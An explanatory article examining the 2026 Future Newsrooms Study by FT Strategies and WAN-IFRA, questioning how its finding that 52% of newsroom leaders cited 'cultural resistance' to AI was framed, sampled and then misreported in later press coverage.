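# The 2026 FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA survey on newsroom resistance to AI

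## The study, its makers and how it became news

The *Future Newsrooms Study 2026*, by Lambertini, MacLeod and colleagues (2026), is a survey report on how news organisations around the world set strategy, organise staff and use technology, including artificial intelligence. FT Strategies, the consultancy arm of the Financial Times, and WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, produced it with support from Arc XP, a company that sells publishing software. The 448 survey respondents came from 86 countries, and most were editors-in-chief, managing editors, chief executives or others of similar rank. The researchers also interviewed 16 editorial and executive leaders and took advice from a board of ten people from the news industry and universities. They plan to repeat the study every year.

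Of the 216 people who answered a question about what was preventing wider use of AI in their newsroom, 52% chose "cultural resistance or scepticism". They could choose several barriers, and 61% chose a lack of technical skills or AI expertise. In July 2026, the lower figure led to headlines about journalists resisting AI.

### Who made the study

FT Strategies says on its home page, *How we can help*, that it has worked with more than 1,000 organisations. The page also features the study. The firm sells AI services, and on a page called *Leading innovation through AI, technology and data* it offers to define and deliver a client's AI strategy, build "practical use cases" and help choose vendors.

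That offer closely matches the study's diagnosis, so a publisher persuaded by the study would have good reason to contact a consultancy. The third most common barrier, selected by 45% of respondents, was "unclear use cases or strategic direction". Lambertini and colleagues propose a remedy for each of the top three barriers: specialised training for the missing skills, a bigger role for journalists in technology to reduce resistance, and better demonstrations of what the tools can do for original reporting.

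WAN-IFRA is a trade body formed in 2009 by the merger of a publishers' federation founded in 1948 and a newspaper-technology association founded in 1961. It campaigns for press freedom and provides advice and training to its members, which include publishers and technology suppliers. Its 80 national member associations represent 18,000 publications in 120 countries. Since publishers employ journalists, WAN-IFRA is on the employers' side in any argument between the two about new tools.

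WAN-IFRA also has a partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI sponsors WAN-IFRA's Newsroom AI Catalyst, a programme in which each participating newsroom agrees to develop an AI prototype, according to WAN-IFRA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. On 17 March 2026, two days before the survey opened, the partners announced a successor programme for 24 media organisations in the Asia-Pacific region and Latin America. Valderrábano (2026) reported in *New 6-month programme from WAN-IFRA and OpenAI supports AI-native product development* that they had already supported more than 140 newsrooms. Participants receive credits for OpenAI's technology. In September, after the study came out, the two organisations announced another programme to encourage AI adoption, for regional publishers in Ukraine, in OpenAI's *Supporting independent journalism in Ukraine* (2026).

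Arc XP grew out of a small team at the Washington Post in 2014. The newspaper still owns it and is one of its customers, as Arc XP's president explained when the company moved into the office of the Post's chief technology officer (Monahan (2025), in *An announcement from Arc XP President Matthew Monahan*). Its software runs more than 3,000 sites. A press release of 13 July, *Publishers Are Losing Their Readers to AI* (2026), announced the launch of Ask The News, an Arc XP product that answers readers' questions from a publisher's own reporting. The company also promotes the study on a page headed *The newsroom playbook is changing. Is yours?*, which includes among its selling points that the biggest barriers to AI adoption are "not technical, but human", a convenient result for a company that sells the technology.

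The two organisations behind the study also overlap a little. Lisa MacLeod, who co-wrote it and is a director at FT Strategies, is a former vice president of the World Association of News Publishers, according to FT Strategies. The advisory board included an executive editor of the Financial Times, but also people from the London School of Economics and the Reuters Institute at Oxford, who have no obvious stake in selling AI.

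The percentages could still be sound, since they come from respondents' own answers, and Lambertini and colleagues print the question and the number of answers with each chart. Commercial interest is more likely to have influenced the choice of questions and the interpretation of the replies. In the introduction, for example, MacLeod complains of "dogged resistance to change" in newsrooms and describes scepticism as "tainting the process of accepting AI tools and opportunities", taking for granted that the tools deserve acceptance. A reporter who had caught one inventing a quotation might call the same attitude good judgement. The study is more than an advertisement, though. Lambertini and colleagues criticise publishers for measuring AI mainly by time saved, and warn that this risks producing the same journalism with fewer people.

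### From fieldwork to headline

The survey ran from 19 March to 24 April 2026. The report came out on 2 June at the World News Congress in Marseille, the annual meeting of publishers and editors. WAN-IFRA announced the release that day in a statement also titled *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (2026).

Resistance to AI was a minor item at that point. BizCommunity's *Survey of 448 Newsroom Leaders Shows Shift From Reach To Audience Relationships* sums up the findings in five points, the first four of which concern audiences, workflows, budgets and trust. The fifth lists cultural resistance, along with skills gaps and limited training, as holding back both AI and "creator-style" journalism, in which reporters present their work as independent online personalities do. The trade site Journalism.co.uk likewise based its headline, *FT Strategies report*, on the four gaps that structure the study.

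The emphasis changed nearly seven weeks after publication. On 20 July, Press Gazette, a British title that covers the news business, ran an article by Mayhew (2026), *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*. It begins, "Journalists are resisting the adoption of artificial intelligence". This claim about journalists' behaviour rests on answers that came mostly from their managers.

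Press Gazette marked Mayhew's article "Partner Content" and "In association with FT Strategies", so it was not independent reporting. The site describes such material as produced in association with its "trusted commercial partners". The article doesn't give the terms of the arrangement, so it is unclear whether FT Strategies paid for it or had any hand in the wording. One sentence reads like the consultancy's own copy. It says that FT Strategies helps media companies "define and deliver an AI strategy", the same phrase the firm uses on its service page. The rest is a fairly full account of the study, including the advice to involve journalists in choosing technology.

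The finding then reached the general press. Later in July the pan-Arab daily Asharq Al-Awsat published *«مقاومة» الصحافيين للذكاء الاصطناعي قد تؤخر اعتماده في غرف الأخبار* (roughly, "Journalists' 'resistance' to AI may delay its adoption in newsrooms"). The newspaper credited Press Gazette for a comment by MacLeod, without mentioning the partner label, and dated the study to 21 July, three months after the fieldwork ended.

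### What else the study covers

The survey had 45 questions, one of which was about barriers to AI. Others covered podcasts, promotion criteria, budgets and whether star reporters should earn more than their colleagues. Lambertini and colleagues group the results into four "gaps" between what newsrooms know they should do and what they manage to do.

The strategy gap is the difference between a newsroom's stated priorities and the stories it chooses each day. According to their leaders, a quarter of newsrooms still choose stories mainly by reacting to events. The audience trust gap concerns publishers that rely on their brand's reputation when, the authors argue, people look for trustworthy individuals, openness about methods and some direct contact. The capability gap concerns structures, tools and decision-making habits that change too slowly to turn a good experiment into routine, and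 its chapter contains the AI barriers. The skills gap concerns staff whose employers expect new skills but do not always provide the means to learn them. AI comes up in all four chapters but is the main subject of none. In its own summary, *The Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (2026), FT Strategies devotes one of five key charts to AI adoption.

### Three kinds of AI use, and who chooses the tools

What counts as resistance to AI depends on the kind of AI. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Cleveland Plain Dealer, an American regional newspaper, offered a reporting fellowship whose holder would file notes to an AI writing tool instead of writing stories. Tani (2026) reports in *It's bots vs. reporters at the AP* that one applicant withdrew after learning this.

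Work is AI-assisted when a person does it with the help of an AI tool. The Philadelphia Inquirer built Scribe, a tool that transcribes videos of public meetings, so its reporters can follow more local councils and school districts than they could attend in person. The reporters still decide what to make of the transcripts.

Agentic AI does more of the job than simpler tools, which answer a single prompt and stop. WAN-IFRA's *AI at work* (2026) describes agents as systems that perform a sequence of tasks with limited human intervention, such as retrieving footage, editing it and preparing the result for distribution. Mediahuis, a European newspaper group with about 2,000 journalists, has been testing agents on "first line" news, the quick initial reports of an event. In Press Gazette's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out first-line news reporting*, the group describes a large database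 of sources, such as parliaments, wire agencies and politicians' social media accounts, and a chain of simple agents that starts with commissioning. It hopes to free its journalists for more demanding work.

The terms overlap. "Generative" refers to what the software produces, while "AI-assisted" and "agentic" describe how much of the work a person still does, and the same language model can be used for all three. A reporter may welcome an AI transcript but refuse to put their byline on an AI draft. Calling that reporter resistant or open to AI would leave out useful information about which uses they accept.

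The reporters, copy editors and photographers who have to work with these tools all day seldom choose them. Only 6% of the study's respondents said that individual desks, such as politics or culture, could decide for themselves to spend money on a new initiative or technology. In most organisations, senior editors or executives decide. Dmitry Shishkin, a media adviser on the study's board, complains that even editors often have little say, because chief technology officers and chief marketing officers buy the tools.

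Early in 2026, a quarrel at the Associated Press, the American news agency, showed how differently managers and reporters can view AI. A senior product manager for AI wrote in internal messages that local newsrooms were short of resources and would turn to AI for help, that many editors would prefer an AI-written article to a human one, and that resistance was "futile". One reporter called the contempt for human writing "insulting and abhorrent". Another staff member felt that the people guiding the decisions lived in a different reality from those doing the reporting. The agency told Tani, an experienced media reporter, that the exchange did not reflect its overall position on AI. His impression is that most rank-and-file journalists deeply distrust the tools and see them as a threat to their livelihoods, while their leaders are friendlier to AI. He gives no figures for this.

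The staff in that exchange objected to the disdain for their writing and to the distance between those who decide and those who report, but not to every use of AI. The study's answer option, "cultural resistance or scepticism", could cover both complaints, as well as doubts about accuracy, fear of redundancy or dislike of change, and managers who ticked it did not have to say which they meant. It is still unclear whether journalists resist AI and, if so, what they resist and why.

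## What newsroom leaders reported about AI

Of the study's 448 respondents, 78% were chief executives, publishers, editors-in-chief, or managing or deputy editors. Most of the others worked in strategy, technology, audience or commercial roles. The published breakdown has no category for reporters, so the respondents' answers about AI mostly describe other people's work.

### Who took part

Lambertini and colleagues recruited respondents by email, LinkedIn promotion and direct invitation. This produced a convenience sample of people the organisers could reach and who chose to reply, rather than a random sample from the world's newsrooms. The call went out to editors and newsroom managers and promised confidentiality to encourage candid answers, according to Al Jazeera's (2026) Arabic coverage of the launch. The announced deadline was 10 April, but the survey stayed open for another two weeks.

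The survey's 45 questions covered seven themes, including technology and AI. Of the 448 respondents, 377 completed the whole survey. The other 71 stopped partway, but the researchers kept their answers because they had finished the strategy section. For most of the AI questions, the researchers also left out anyone who answered "unsure". The results for the main AI questions are therefore based on between 365 and 397 people, and the results for the question about barriers on only 216.

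Of the respondents, 43% were from Europe, 19% from North America, 16% from the Middle East and Africa, 11% from South and Southeast Asia, 6% from Latin America, and 5% from East Asia and Oceania. The median newsroom had 50 full-time staff, and 37% had 25 or fewer. Just over half of the organisations were founded before 1990. Each response counts equally, whether the editor has a staff of ten or 800, so the percentages can't be converted into shares of journalists. The share of journalists who use AI could be much higher or lower than the share of leaders who report widespread use.

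The researchers held the 16 interviews online and kept them anonymous unless the interviewee agreed to be quoted. Members of the advisory board each gave a one-hour interview, reviewed the questionnaire and later discussed the results together. Three days after the survey closed, 20 publishers from eight countries joined a 90-minute workshop, run with the University of Lancashire, that was partly about the problems AI causes in editorial work. These conversations shaped how the researchers interpreted the figures, but did little to widen the range of people heard, since the interviewees were also leaders and none of the people quoted by name is identified as a reporter.

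### How much newsrooms use AI

Transcription and translation are by far the most common uses of AI. For each task, between 380 and 383 respondents said whether AI was "fully agentic", "AI-assisted", "experimental" or "not used" in their daily production. For transcription and translation, 68% said AI-assisted and 10% fully agentic, so a person usually still does part of the work. Together, these make up the 78% that the study reports as using AI "in some way". For every other task, fully agentic use was 4% or less.

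The figures for the other tasks are harder to interpret. Lambertini and colleagues write that a "more typical range" of 21% to 40% of respondents use AI "to some degree" for these tasks. But their chart shows that 43% do not use it for performance analysis, the tracking of how stories do with audiences, so 57% use it at least experimentally, well above that range. The most likely explanation is that the range excludes newsrooms that called their use experimental, as the 78% figure for transcription does. If so, and if performance analysis falls within the range, at least 17% of respondents were experimenting with AI for that task.

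The study's text makes newsrooms that are trying out a tool look like non-users. This matters for the question of resistance because those newsrooms have neither adopted nor rejected the tool. The published numbers don't make clear how many newsrooms are trying out tools for tasks such as copy-editing or image creation.

The authors attribute the uneven use to risk. They argue that drafting, story ideas and image generation are close to the core of journalists' work, and that readers can see the mistakes and blame the journalist, whereas staff can correct a bad transcript before anyone outside sees it. This is plausible, and it would make caution a sensible response to the tools. But respondents didn't give reasons when they answered this question, and risk can't be the whole explanation. A mistake in an AI summary of last week's traffic wouldn't embarrass anyone in public, yet more than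 four in ten newsrooms don't use AI for performance analysis. Perhaps their existing analytics software is good enough. The chart also has no separate category for drafting, the use reporters might mind most.

Leaders also said how far they agreed that AI usage was "widespread across my newsroom". Of the 365 whose answers the researchers counted, 178 (49%) disagreed, 69 (19%) neither agreed nor disagreed, and 118 (32%) agreed. This is compatible with the 78% for transcription, because a newsroom where six reporters out of fifty transcribe their interviews with AI would count as using it for transcription, but its leader probably wouldn't call AI usage widespread. What counts as "widespread" is also a matter of judgement, and a leader impatient for change may set the bar higher than one who is content with the pace.

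Technical conditions seem to partly affect how much a newsroom uses AI. Lambertini and colleagues found that newsrooms with well-organised metadata, the labels that record what an archive item is about and let software find it, reported using AI more. The groups compared were small (32 newsrooms with low use and 59 with high use), and organisations might improve their metadata because they already take AI seriously. Still, reporters have a practical reason to ignore a tool that can't find their own newspaper's articles.

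The researchers also looked for signs that using AI makes newsrooms want more of it. They asked leaders how they would like journalists to file stories a year from now, if AI could turn one piece of reporting into several formats. In the most automated option, a journalist would upload material such as data and interviews, and AI would write all the versions. Among leaders of newsrooms with low AI use, 6% chose this option, compared with 11% in newsrooms with high use. The authors conclude that experience with AI "is slowly translating into a broader appetite for automation". Based on the published sample sizes, however, those percentages represent roughly 11 people out of 178 and 13 out of 118, a difference that could easily be chance. Even in the newsrooms that used AI most, about nine in ten leaders did not choose this option.

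### What leaders said was in the way

The question behind the headlines was, "What is the primary barrier(s) preventing wider AI adoption by your newsroom?" The researchers left out "other" and published these results for the 216 people who remained:

| Barrier | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of internal technical skills or AI expertise | 61% | 132 |
| Cultural resistance or scepticism | 52% | 112 |
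| Unclear use cases or strategic direction | 45% | 97 |
| Insufficient budget or investment capacity | 29% | 63 |
| Data infrastructure limitations | 28% | 60 |
| Lack of clear ethical or editorial guidelines | 27% | 58 |
| Legal, compliance or copyright concerns | 21% | 45 |
| Union agreements or labour constraints | 7% | 15 |

The shares add up to 270%, so respondents named about 2.7 barriers each on average, and cultural resistance was usually one of several. Mayhew reported that 52% had called it "the biggest barrier", but respondents did not have to rank their answers, and more of them chose skills. The small number of respondents also limits how far the figures apply to newsrooms in general.

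Lambertini and colleagues describe the top three barriers as "primarily people- and mindset-based" instead of technical. That label fits cultural resistance. A shortage of technical skills involves people but not necessarily their mindset, since someone can be keen on AI and still not know how to use it. Unclear direction is mainly a failure of management, and the respondents who chose it were largely those responsible for providing direction. The same is true of the 27% who said their newsroom lacked clear guidelines. Many of the barriers that leaders reported were therefore ones they could remove themselves.

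Union agreements came last by a long way, at 7%. Union contracts may seldom stop employers from using AI tools, or many of the respondents may run newsrooms without a union. The study doesn't report how many had one, so the 7% is a poor guide to how much unions matter where they exist.

Money ranked lower as an obstacle to AI than as an obstacle to newsrooms' goals in general. In a separate question, 388 leaders named the two biggest factors that might keep their newsroom from reaching its general goals. Financial pressure came first at 61%, followed by skills or talent gaps at 40% and organisational culture at 28%. For AI, lack of budget came fourth and culture second. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the general question allowed only two answers, but the order clearly differs. This fits what leaders said about spending. Newsrooms whose budgets had shrunk had tended to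 make cuts outside technology, and those with growing budgets planned to spend more on it.

Leaders were less willing to spend money on addressing the barriers they complained about most. When 423 of them divided a hypothetical one-off grant among seven purposes, they gave an average of 20% to technology and infrastructure (median 20%) and 15% to "upskilling and culture" (median 10%). Their answers varied widely, and the grant was for editorial projects in general, not just AI. Even so, if skills and culture were what held AI back, one might expect leaders to spend more on them than on technology.

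### Time saved, jobs and output

Leaders also named their main measure of success for AI in 2026. Of 390 respondents, 42% chose time savings. In total, 28% chose audience engagement, the volume of material published or revenue. The remaining 30% chose cost reduction or had not settled on a measure. Lambertini and colleagues see a mismatch, because audience engagement was the goal leaders most often listed among their top three for the year, but few judged AI by it.

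The study also has no data on what newsrooms do with the time AI saves. An hour that a reporter no longer spends typing up an interview could go into a second interview or an extra story for the website, or it could let the newsroom cut its payroll. FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA say efficiency gains have "yet to meaningfully free up capacity", because 402 leaders expected reporters to spend 38% of their week on production and only 11% on work after publication, such as replying to readers. These shares don't come from timesheets, and there is no earlier survey to compare them with, so they can't show whether AI has freed any time.

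The answers about jobs suggest that newsrooms may use some of the savings to reduce staff. Asked whether advances in AI would reduce the number of people employed in their newsroom over the next three years, 43% of 367 leaders agreed slightly or strongly. Agreement was more common than disagreement or neither agreeing nor disagreeing, but it fell short of a majority. A page heading in the study nevertheless reads "Most newsrooms expect headcounts to shrink", and Mayhew also calls the 43% a majority.

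Of 390 newsroom leaders, 39% expected their newsroom's average daily output to rise in the next 12 months, 45% expected it to stay the same and 16% expected it to fall. Newsrooms that depend mainly on advertising were more likely to expect an increase (45%) than those that depend on subscriptions and other reader payments (33%), as one would expect if more pages mean more advertisements.

The results on job losses and higher output don't show that leaders want fewer people to produce more. The output question covered one year and did not mention AI. Lambertini and colleagues also don't say how many leaders expected both, so the two groups may overlap a lot or hardly at all. Meier (2026), in *Newsrooms Must Look Beyond Efficiencies and Risk Management*, a report for the trade site VideoWeek, encouraged that conclusion by wrongly giving three years as the period for both results.

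The forecast is important in itself because the people who made it decide on hiring and redundancies, and they were speaking about their own newsrooms, not the industry at large. For a good share of these editors and executives, the discussion evidently hasn't moved on from AI replacing journalists, although Adriaan Basson, who edits the South African site News24, says in the study that it has moved on to AI strengthening them.

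Only 14% of the 397 leaders who responded were very or extremely confident that their newsroom's tools and technology were "fit for purpose or future-proofed", and 20% were not at all confident. The question combined two different things, since a tool can work well today and be obsolete in two years. It also covered all newsroom technology, including publishing systems that have nothing to do with AI. Still, the answers make the talk of resistance look a little different, because reporters who doubt the tools may agree with the leaders who buy or approve them. Low confidence was less common among leaders of newsrooms where journalists had a part in technology decisions.

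Leaders were concerned about their staff's skills in general, including AI skills, and more so when they looked ahead. While 55% agreed that their staff had the skills to meet current goals, only 39% thought the same skills would be enough in three years. Of the 409 leaders who chose up to three skills to prioritise for the future, 56% included "tech-enabled journalism", the most popular choice. This category includes writing instructions for AI, programming, and investigating with satellite images and other public data.

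### Faster, more, different

Lambertini and colleagues sort newsrooms' uses of AI into three levels of "maturity". They derived the levels from an interview with Gina Chua, a member of the advisory board. Chua directs the Tow-Knight Center, a journalism centre at the City University of New York, and is an editor at the news site Semafor.

At the first level, "faster", AI automates a task that the newsroom already does. The usual example is transcription, and success is measured by time saved. At the second, "more", AI produces more of a familiar product, such as summaries of company earnings, and success means a larger output. At the third, "different", AI makes possible journalism that the newsroom could not do before, such as using an agent to monitor sources, and success means a new editorial capability. The New York Times has a roughly similar tool that summarises new podcasts from the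 "manosphere", a loose network of online shows about masculinity, so that its journalists can track political talk that nobody has time to listen to in full.

According to the scheme, most newsrooms are at the first level, the second is common and the third is rare. The survey did not measure this directly. The closest evidence is the question about success, where 42% chose time savings, the first-level measure, which is short of a majority. No more than 10% chose volume, the measure for the second level, although that level is supposedly common. The classification is better understood as an experienced editor's impression.

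The scheme is useful because the three kinds of use affect journalists differently. Faster transcription removes a chore, automated earnings summaries may eliminate someone's job, and an agent that watches hundreds of sources could give a reporter leads that they would otherwise have missed. But the boundaries are hard to draw. The study puts a publisher that produces very local news with AI agents at the third level, "different", while a reporter who used to cover those towns might well classify it as "more".

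Calling the levels stages of maturity also assumes that newsrooms progress by finding more ambitious uses for AI, which leaves no place for a well-founded decision to stop. If an editor tried AI for drafting, found too many errors and decided to use it only for transcripts, that newsroom would sit at the bottom of the scale, next to one whose editor had never thought about the matter.

### Resistance as "a framing problem"

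The study's explanation of resistance rests on the same assumption. "Cultural resistance is a framing problem," Lambertini and colleagues write. They reason that people outside the newsroom too often decide what AI is for, and that few newsrooms have editorial staff whose job is AI. As a result, they argue, journalists hear about the technology in terms that mean little to them, such as hours saved, and react badly. They therefore advise giving journalists a bigger part in decisions about technology.

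This is kinder to journalists than MacLeod's introduction because it puts much of the responsibility on management, but it still treats resistance as something to overcome.

Some objections surely rest on a misunderstanding. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and gave up may not know what the current tools can do. The study gives the example of Freja Sofia Kalderén, a development editor at the Nordic publisher Bonnier, who kept meeting colleagues in the lift who said that AI "just hallucinates", meaning that it makes things up. Kalderén responded with workshops on what AI is and what it is good for. The colleagues may have been using the tool for the wrong job, but they were also describing a real fault, which workshops don't fix.

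Fear of redundancy is even harder to attribute to framing. Of the leaders who answered the question, 43% shared reporters' belief that AI will lead to job losses in their newsrooms. Better communication could make reporters less suspicious of management, or more suspicious if management were frank, but it wouldn't change the expected job losses. A promise about staffing or a say in how the newsroom uses the time it saves might change them, but management would need to negotiate these with staff more than improve its messaging.

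The survey had no question about what staff objected to, so it can't show which explanation is right. The authors and their advisers proposed the framing theory. It would be most convincing where journalists dropped their objections after learning more about the tools, while the tools and the employer's plans stayed the same.

### How the industry reacted

Later in June, FT Strategies (2026) published its own account of how the industry had received the study. It described the reaction as "not surprise so much as recognition" and grouped dozens of comments from executives and other industry figures under five themes. The AI theme is headed "AI shouldn't be used to make bad decisions, faster".

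That line is similar to a remark by Camilla Bath, who leads programmes at the World Press Institute. Most newsrooms plan a story for a channel, such as the website or the printed paper, before they think about who it is for. Bath argued that if they then judge AI by efficiency, it may help them do the wrong thing faster. She shares the study's general outlook, but her criticism of how newsrooms use AI is more pointed than anything the study attributes to reluctant journalists.

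Sofia Victoria Delgado, a consultant who used to run audience growth at the British news site Metro.co.uk, was the only commentator whose views the article connects with cultural resistance. To address it, Delgado said, newsrooms need a goal and agreement on which performance measures matter. Nate Kelly of WordPress VIP, which sells publishing software, was more optimistic, pointing to job titles such as "Senior Editor, AI Innovation" as a sign that newsrooms were using AI to do better and more distinctive work. The researchers picked those titles as examples of new kinds of role from the 6,687 LinkedIn job advertisements the study analysed. Job advertisements show what employers hope for, and it is too early to tell from them whether the work has improved.

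The people FT Strategies names are consultants, heads of programmes, a lecturer, a software company's representative and others in similar positions. Two of them, Hannah Sarney of the Financial Times and Renée Kaplan of Substack, sat on the study's advisory board, so it is not very surprising that they found its results familiar. The article quotes nobody who speaks as a working reporter or for a union, so the published reaction, like the survey, omits the views of the people said to be resisting.

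## How much weight the 52% figure can bear

The 52% comes from a question in which Lambertini and colleagues asked leaders for the "primary barrier(s)" to wider AI use and let them tick more than one. The wording is awkward because "primary" suggests the main obstacle while the bracketed plural invites a list. Respondents typically ticked several, at about 2.7 each. A leader who thought staff resistance was the only barrier therefore counts the same as one who added it as an afterthought to skills and budget.

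### The missing respondents

The chart of barriers covers 216 people, while the survey's other main questions about AI drew between 365 and 397 answers. Lambertini and colleagues don't say why the chart covers fewer people, so any explanation is conjecture, though some fit the numbers better than others.

Dropout can't fully explain why 232 of the 448 respondents are missing from the chart. Only 71 people left the survey unfinished, so at least 161 completed it and still don't appear.

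According to a note under the chart, the researchers left out respondents who selected "Other". That would account for all 161 only if more than four in ten of the 377 people who finished the survey chose "Other". This is possible, especially if the researchers also removed people who ticked it alongside a listed barrier. But it would be a striking result, because the list would have failed to cover what a large minority of leaders had in mind.

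The researchers may also have shown the question only to some people, such as leaders who had not said that AI was already in wide use. The group sizes roughly fit. When asked whether AI usage was widespread in their newsroom, 178 leaders disagreed and 69 were neutral, for a total of 247, and removing 31 who chose "Other" would leave 216. But it is easy to make numbers fit after the fact, and the researchers normally note when a question went to only some respondents. They did so for two questions about working with online creators, and they labelled the charts on budget cuts and increases with the newsrooms covered, but the barrier chart has no such label.

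Or perhaps leaders could skip the question, and those who saw no barrier did. None of the published options let them say they saw no barrier.

The reason for the gap affects what the 52% is a percentage of. If the question went only to newsrooms where AI was not yet in wide use, or if leaders with no complaints skipped it, the figure describes newsrooms that have a problem, and the share among all the newsrooms surveyed would probably be lower. If "Other" explains the gap, the 52% could be too high or too low. Without any assumption about the missing 232, the share of the full sample that saw cultural resistance as a barrier could range from 25%, if none of them did, to 77%, if all of them did. The true share is unlikely to be near either end, but the published data don't allow a narrower range.

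### What the numbers allow

With a base of 216, 52% means 112 or 113 people. Exactly half would be 108, so the claim that "more than half" of leaders reported cultural resistance depends on four or five of them.

Applying the 52% to the advertised sample of 448 gives 233 people, about twice the real number. The mistake is easy to make because the study's executive summary mentions the 448 responses but gives the 52% without the number of respondents it is based on. Arc XP's promotional page does the same under the words "448 newsroom leaders", and so does Mayhew's article in Press Gazette.

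If the 216 respondents were a random sample of the world's newsroom leaders, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 216), or about seven percentage points either way. The true share would then probably lie between 45% and 59%, so even on this generous assumption, the survey could not establish that most leaders see resistance as a barrier.

The assumption is false, however, because the respondents decided for themselves whether to take part. The formula works when chance decides who gets into a sample, because the size of chance errors is predictable. The American pollsters' association, AAPOR, explains in *Margin of Sampling Error* (2023) that the measure does not apply to opt-in online surveys. In *Opt-in Online Research*, a talk at AAPOR's conference in May, Langer (2026) quoted the association's warning that reporting a margin for such samples is "misleading". The seven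 points are useful only as a reminder that 216 is a small number. They leave out any error that comes from who chose to reply, which could be larger.

The organisers recruited widely. FT Strategies addressed its call to newsroom leaders and strategists, but *Future Newsrooms Study*, a notice on the site of GFMD, a network that supports journalism, described the survey as "open to all journalists".

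This recruitment may have raised or lowered the result. FT Strategies sent some invitations directly, and it has many contacts at publishers already working with AI. It reports on the page for its AI Lab, a training and consulting programme, that it has supported more than 200 news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa with AI projects since 2022. If many respondents came from these organisations, the survey over-represents newsrooms that have pushed AI hard enough to run into objections. On the other hand, editors sceptical of AI may have ignored a survey about newsroom transformation, and they might have had the most resistance to report.

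Skills clearly came first in this survey, about 20 people ahead of cultural resistance, but it is less certain that they would come first among newsroom leaders in general. Many leaders must have ticked both answers, but the study doesn't report how many, and without that number one can't work out how easily chance could produce such a lead.

The survey's question about newsrooms' general goals offers a rough comparison. Of 388 leaders, 28% (about 109) saw organisational culture as a limit on those goals. Nearly the same number reported cultural resistance to AI, but out of a much smaller group.

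The two-answer limit on the general question exaggerates the gap between 28% and 52%. Culture makes up about 14% of all answers to the general question and 19% of those to the AI question. Culture does seem to hinder AI more than a newsroom's other plans, but not twice as much. "Organisational culture" is also the broader term. It could include secretive managers or conflict between the newsroom and the sales department, as well as reporters who dislike new tools.

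### Leaders answering for their staff

Most respondents were describing other people's attitudes. Editors can judge these reasonably well, because they notice who turns up to training, which tools nobody opens and what people complain about in meetings. In a newsroom of 50, the median size in the survey, an editor probably knows most of the staff personally. Reports of resistance from more than a hundred leaders are therefore good evidence that some exists.

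The leaders also had no obvious reason to blame their staff unfairly. The survey was confidential, and 45% of them chose unclear use cases or direction, which reflects on their own leadership. Leaders who admit that are more believable when they say their staff are part of the problem.

An editor can't so easily see the reason for someone's behaviour. A reporter who never opens the new AI tool may object to it on principle, have found it unreliable, or be on deadline all day. FT Strategies has itself collected evidence that the last explanation is common. Its earlier survey, *Behind the headlines*, covered more than 1,900 employees at 19 news organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Of these, 34% mentioned insufficient training as an obstacle to wider use, and 28% mentioned a lack of time to learn. Only 3% were openly pessimistic about AI.

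That survey included staff outside the newsroom, and editorial employees were less enthusiastic than senior leaders. Some employees may also have hesitated to sound negative to a consultancy that advises publishers. Still, in a 2025 article, Levesque and Gould, FT Strategies' managing director and its AI lead, concluded from the research that many journalists see AI's potential but lack the support to use it meaningfully. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a story about resistance, but editors could see some of those journalists as resistant.

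The answer option makes this worse by combining scepticism, a belief that may be correct, with resistance, which is something people do. A court reporter might doubt everything a chatbot produces and still use it every day, checking each name and date against the record. A photographer might have no opinion about AI's accuracy but refuse to use it because it threatens their job. Either could lead an editor to tick "cultural resistance or scepticism", although only the photographer is resisting AI.

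The option also does not specify whose resistance it means. It could refer to reporters, as readers have generally assumed, but it could equally refer to section heads, the owner's family or the person answering the survey, since an editor-in-chief who distrusts AI is a considerable barrier to its adoption.

The survey also did not measure how strong the resistance was or estimate how many employees in each newsroom objected. A leader could tick the box because one well-known columnist had written an angry email or because the entire staff had refused to use a new system. The 52% is therefore not the share of journalists who resist AI, or the share of newsrooms where most journalists do.

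The published list of barriers included copyright, budget and data infrastructure, but it also had no option for tools that made too many mistakes or were not good enough for the job. A leader who had held back for this reason could choose "scepticism", which would record a fault in the product as an attitude among the staff, or "Other", whose answers the researchers left out. FT Strategies had reason to expect the complaint, because inaccurate output and copyright were the main worries of newsroom and content teams in its employee survey.

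This omission is probably the question's most serious weakness, because the right remedy depends on why staff resist. If the 112 leaders were mostly describing staff who dislike change, persuasion and training are sensible remedies. If many were describing staff who had tried the tools and found errors, the remedy is better tools or different uses for the current ones. Readers can't tell from the survey how many of the 112 were describing each case.

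### How the finding changed in the retelling

Early coverage mostly got the ranking right. Two days after the study came out, Meier listed skills gaps, cultural resistance and unclear use cases, in that order. Al Jazeera's Arabic summary used the same order but called the second "internal resistance". Later in June, FT Strategies' *Newsrooms know where they need to go* (2026) also correctly placed cultural resistance after skills gaps.

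The ranking error began in July, when Mayhew's partner article in Press Gazette called resistance "the biggest barrier", even though the same sentence gives a higher figure for lack of skills. The word "primary" in the question may have caused the confusion, since someone who overlooked that respondents could choose several answers would take each one to be a respondent's single main barrier.

Mayhew's other numerical error is calling the 43% who expected job losses a majority. That is about 158 of 367 leaders, or about 26 short of a majority. The error may well have come from the study's own heading about shrinking headcounts.

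Whether FT Strategies shares responsibility for the article depends on what the "Partner Content" label means. Press Gazette's *Editorial standards/Complaints and Corrections* lists it among the labels for material that an advertiser has paid for and has editorial control over. FT Strategies therefore probably paid for the article and could have corrected it. This is not quite proof, because the policy doesn't say that the label is used only for such material. If FT Strategies did have editorial control, it allowed a stronger claim than the one it had published itself a few weeks earlier.

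Asharq Al-Awsat, which cites Press Gazette, repeated the "biggest barrier" error. It reported that 52% of participants considered journalists' "cultural resistance" the most prominent obstacle, which adds a second error, because the answer option doesn't mention journalists. It also wrongly dated the study to 21 July, probably taking the date from Press Gazette's article, which was last updated that day.

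Il Corriere del Giorno, an Italian news site, was more careful with the 52%, saying only that this share reported cultural resistance that slows things down. But it misreported another finding. Lambertini and colleagues found that 57% of organisations had no AI representation in the newsroom, either because they had no dedicated AI lead (34%) or because executives outside editorial held the responsibility (23%). The Italian article said that 57% of newsrooms had not yet integrated AI into their workflow.

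These are very different claims, because a newspaper where every reporter transcribes interviews with AI would still belong to the 57% if nobody in the newsroom was in charge of AI. The Italian version also contradicts the study's finding that 78% of respondents use AI for transcription and translation. Mayhew had changed the figure's meaning in another way, describing it as the share of newsrooms with no AI "experts", although the question was about who had authority over AI, not who understood it.

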